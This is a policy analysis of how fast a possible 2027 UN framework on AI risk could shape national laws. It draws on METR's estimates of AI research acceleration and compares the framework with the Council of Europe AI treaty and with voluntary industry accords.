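Verifying limits on training would be difficult even with a developer's help. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's report and other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If evaluators with that much access could conclude only that a crossing was plausible, a rival government with less access would struggle to prove a violation.

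The training table may be too pessimistic, however. If racing ahead endangers the country that does it, the payoff of 4 could fall below 3, and neither country would gain by abandoning limits that the other kept. Penalties would matter less, though each country would still want proof that the other was complying. Some developers seem to see the risks this way. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown in September 2026, although the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

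The US government appears to see AI development as a race. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump expects a winner and a loser, with no second place. Asked about working with China, he said, "Why would I want to do anything?" Yet the two countries had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. This is roughly what we would expect from the tables, since a channel is useful only if both sides use it, and neither has to slow down to do so.

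### The UN call of November 2026

On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Express Tribune. The UN's own news service, in an article republished by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reported only that he called on governments to "begin discussions" on a framework, which they could do by November 2027 without agreeing on anything.

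The framework would cover shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that lack the means to carry it out. Guterres also wants countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Most of these items resemble choosing a report form. Independent evaluation is harder, because a government may not want outsiders inspecting its most advanced models. None of the items would limit training. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres had said in September that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem.

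The UN has two new bodies that could help prepare such a text. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says a report from Guterres's advisory body on AI helped bring about both. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The panel presented a preliminary report there, warning that safeguards were falling behind AI's capabilities (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*, 2026).

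The panel could influence whether governments race or show restraint, as well as the details of testing. If its evidence convinced the American and Chinese governments that racing was dangerous for the country doing it, they would have more reason to want limits. But both have their own experts and might not accept the panel's evidence.

Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. UNESCO says that all 193 of its members adopted its AI Recommendation in 2021. These claims are hard to reconcile unless many governments voted for the text without much discussion. If so, a large vote for a new UN framework would be weak evidence of how many countries intended to act on it.

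Adopting a substantial text within one year would be fast for the UN. According to the United Nations, agreements reached in 2024 gave these bodies their mandate, so they took about two years to hold a first meeting. UNESCO also took two years to write its Recommendation. The OECD took only one, but far fewer governments had to agree. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and the UN had not chosen a successor by late November. A 20% chance that member states adopt a substantial text by November 2027 seems reasonable.

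### Estimated dates for national laws

The table assumes that UN members adopt a nonbinding text in November 2027. The dates and percentages are this report's estimates. Each date range comes from adding the shortest and longest lags in a set of past cases to November 2027. The last column gives the chance that, by the later date, at least one law of the listed kind cites the UN text or visibly borrows from it. For limits on development, it gives the chance that both the United States and China have such laws.

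| Content of the law | Past cases | Lag in months | Dates | Chance by the later date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | Four laws that copied the OECD's wording | 6–19 | May 2028–June 2029 | 45% |
| Duties to publish safety frameworks or report incidents | The EU code and three US state laws, after Seoul | 13–25 | December 2028–December 2029 | 30% |
| General AI act | South Korea, Japan and Vietnam, after the OECD and UNESCO texts | 37–78 | December 2030–May 2034 | 60% |
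| Binding limits on development | The OECD's work on bribery; the FATF's on terrorist financing | 42–168 | May 2031–November 2041 | 10% |

The range for definitions leaves out Peru, which took 49 months, because the question is when the first statute would appear. In the fastest cases, legislators were already writing the bills. The UN text might also lack a compact definition, as UNESCO's did. The 45% combines a 65% chance that the text has one with a 70% chance that some legislature then copies it in time.

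There is perhaps an 85% chance that another jurisdiction will require frontier developers to publish frameworks or report incidents by the end of 2029, but drafters could copy California instead of the UN text. If about a third of that probability involves a law that draws on the UN text, the chance of such a law is roughly 30%. Confidence in the dates is low, because the three state laws are close to a single case and the Seoul commitments may not have caused any of them. The laws would also take effect later than the table suggests. The state laws took or will take effect 19 to 31 months after Seoul, and the same lag after the UN text would mean June 2029 to June 2030.

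The lags for general AI acts are even less reliable. South Korea, Japan and Vietnam passed their laws within a year of each other, although the OECD and UNESCO texts came out 30 months apart, so other events, such as ChatGPT's release and the EU's legislation, probably determined the timing. The 60% is higher than the other figures mainly because it allows more time and many countries could pass such an act. A country with a bill already pending could also add UN wording shortly before the vote, as Peru did with the OECD's. Judging by earlier texts such as the OECD's privacy Guidelines, most countries would take much longer.

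No past case closely resembles binding limits on AI development. The OECD's bribery recommendation led to a convention in 42 months, largely because the United States pressed other members to match its own ban. An equivalent for AI would be an American law limiting training, followed by pressure on China to pass one, but Trump has promised never to "stifle" the technology. The FATF's standards on terrorist financing took about 14 years to produce strong laws in more than 100 countries, even though the FATF publicly lists countries that fall short. The chance that both the United States and China will have binding limits on AI development by May 2031 is probably no more than 2%.

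All these percentages apply only if the UN adopts the text on time. Multiplied by the 20% chance of that, they fall to 9%, 6%, 12% and 2%. Governments could still adopt a text later, which would delay all the dates. A serious AI accident could bring the dates forward by years.

### Counting developers instead of countries

The number of countries with a law is a poor measure of how much frontier AI those laws cover. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. If every other country limited the use of its own supercomputers, their laws would together cover only about a quarter of that computing power.

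One law can have more effect than many if it applies where frontier developers are based. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so one state statute reaches most of the best-known American developers. A new Chinese law requiring developers to publish safety frameworks would probably have more effect than fifty such laws in countries without a frontier developer. A better measure than the number of countries with such laws would be the share of frontier developers, weighted by the capability of their models, that face an enforceable duty.

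Countries without AI developers can influence companies by setting conditions on access to their markets. The EU's rules apply to American companies that sell models there. At the Barbados summit, French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to gain market access, according to allAfrica. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. If large markets adopted his proposal, companies that rejected this nonbinding text would face a penalty similar to the one that made the FATF's standards effective.

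Small states have less bargaining power. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to be able to cut off a company's AI models in an emergency, and said this has to be "a condition of the sale". A developer would lose little by refusing to sell to Barbados, but would find it harder to refuse a large group of countries using the same contract. Those countries would have to coordinate to draft a standard contract, and a nonbinding text could help them do that.

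The number of participating countries also matters more for incident reports than for limits on training. An AI agent trained in California could attack a bank in Barbados, and other countries would learn about it sooner if Barbados used the same report form they did.

### How much AI could change during the lag

The same lag matters more if AI is improving faster. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing. It estimated that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the benchmark scores behind this estimate grew 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval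 1.5–2.8).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

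The table converts the estimated lags into months of progress at the earlier rate. It assumes that the faster rate stays constant.

| Content of the law | Lag in months | Equivalent if progress is 1.4 times as fast | Equivalent if 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition | 6–19 | 8–27 | 11–36 |
| Publication and reporting duties | 13–25 | 18–35 | 25–48 |
| General AI act | 37–78 | 52–109 | 70–148 |

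At the higher rate, by the time even the fastest general AI act in this range came, AI would have advanced as much as in almost six years at the earlier rate. For comparison, ChatGPT was released only four years before Guterres's call. The acceleration could slow, but Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

Faster progress makes some rules obsolete sooner than others. A duty to report serious incidents can apply to models that do not exist yet. Training-computation thresholds, like those in California's law and the EU AI Act, could become outdated much sooner. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so models could become considerably more dangerous without their training crossing a fixed threshold. A UN text that copied today's thresholds could therefore be out of date before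 any legislature enacted them.

### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

Governments could try to avoid the weaknesses of soft law by negotiating a treaty, and the Council of Europe has already produced one. Its AI convention dates from 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul company commitments. The two texts have different aims, since the treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but their speed can be roughly compared.

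By 23 October 2026, more than 29 months after its adoption, the treaty had 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The treaty was not yet in force. The United States had signed but not ratified it, and China had not signed. By then, the EU code was in use, California's safety law was in force, and New York and Illinois had enacted similar laws.

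The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. It then takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month wait. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. If October's total still stood and four more signatories, including three members, ratified in December 2026, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027 at the latest. That would be more than 34 months after its adoption, and a slower pace seems likely.

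The treaty's only ratification, by the EU, covers 27 countries, but it probably adds little for companies there. The AI Act had been in force for almost two years when the Council of Europe (2026) announced the ratification in May, and the EU declared that it would use that act to apply the treaty to private companies. The treaty also lets governments choose how to address the risks from companies. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them directly, while Ukraine promised only "other appropriate measures". A binding treaty can therefore leave the most important decisions about companies to national law, much as a recommendation does.

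The treaty's advantage is that once a government ratifies it, that government can't abandon its obligations simply by changing its policy, and other parties can object to a breach as a violation of international law. But the treaty doesn't limit frontier training. A treaty that did would need the United States and China to join, as well as a way to detect violations.

### Too slow, or the fastest option

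The argument that soft law is too slow rests on how fast models improve and which rules come first, as well as on the estimated dates. Laws following a 2027 text might require companies to publish frameworks by 2029 or 2030, but by then the frameworks would cover far more capable models. Governments would also adopt definitions first and limits last, if at all, so the least protective measures would arrive soonest. The UN's scientific panel has warned that AI is "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026).

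Governments could also use a nonbinding text as an excuse to delay legislation. In September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the auditors' findings. Companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" eventually, but earlier the same day Trump had said the government wouldn't limit AI development. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

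Companies can act on a nonbinding text before any legislature does. Several published their first safety framework within nine months of signing the Seoul commitments, although the frameworks were often vague. Because there are so few frontier developers, a handful of such decisions can change practice across much of the industry. Measuring only the time until a statute passes therefore overstates how long the text takes to have any effect.

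A text agreed in advance can also save time in a crisis. Legislators copied the OECD's revised definition within months because they wanted AI laws and the wording was ready. If a serious accident in 2029 persuaded governments to regulate, an agreed incident form and testing method could save them the one to two years that the OECD and UNESCO needed to write their texts. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, that period would bring as much progress as 23 to 46 months did before. Saving this time seems the best reason to adopt a text in 2027, even if few countries would legislate at once.

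National legislatures can act faster than this. Colorado's AI bill took 37 days from introduction to enactment, and Vietnam drafted its law in 15 weeks. A government that urgently wants to bind a developer within its jurisdiction should pass a statute rather than wait for the UN. Soft law is probably the quickest way to get many governments to use the same definitions, tests and report forms. Limits on training depend less on whether the text is binding than on whether the United States and China want limits and can verify them, and neither a recommendation nor a treaty can supply both the desire for limits and the ability to verify them.
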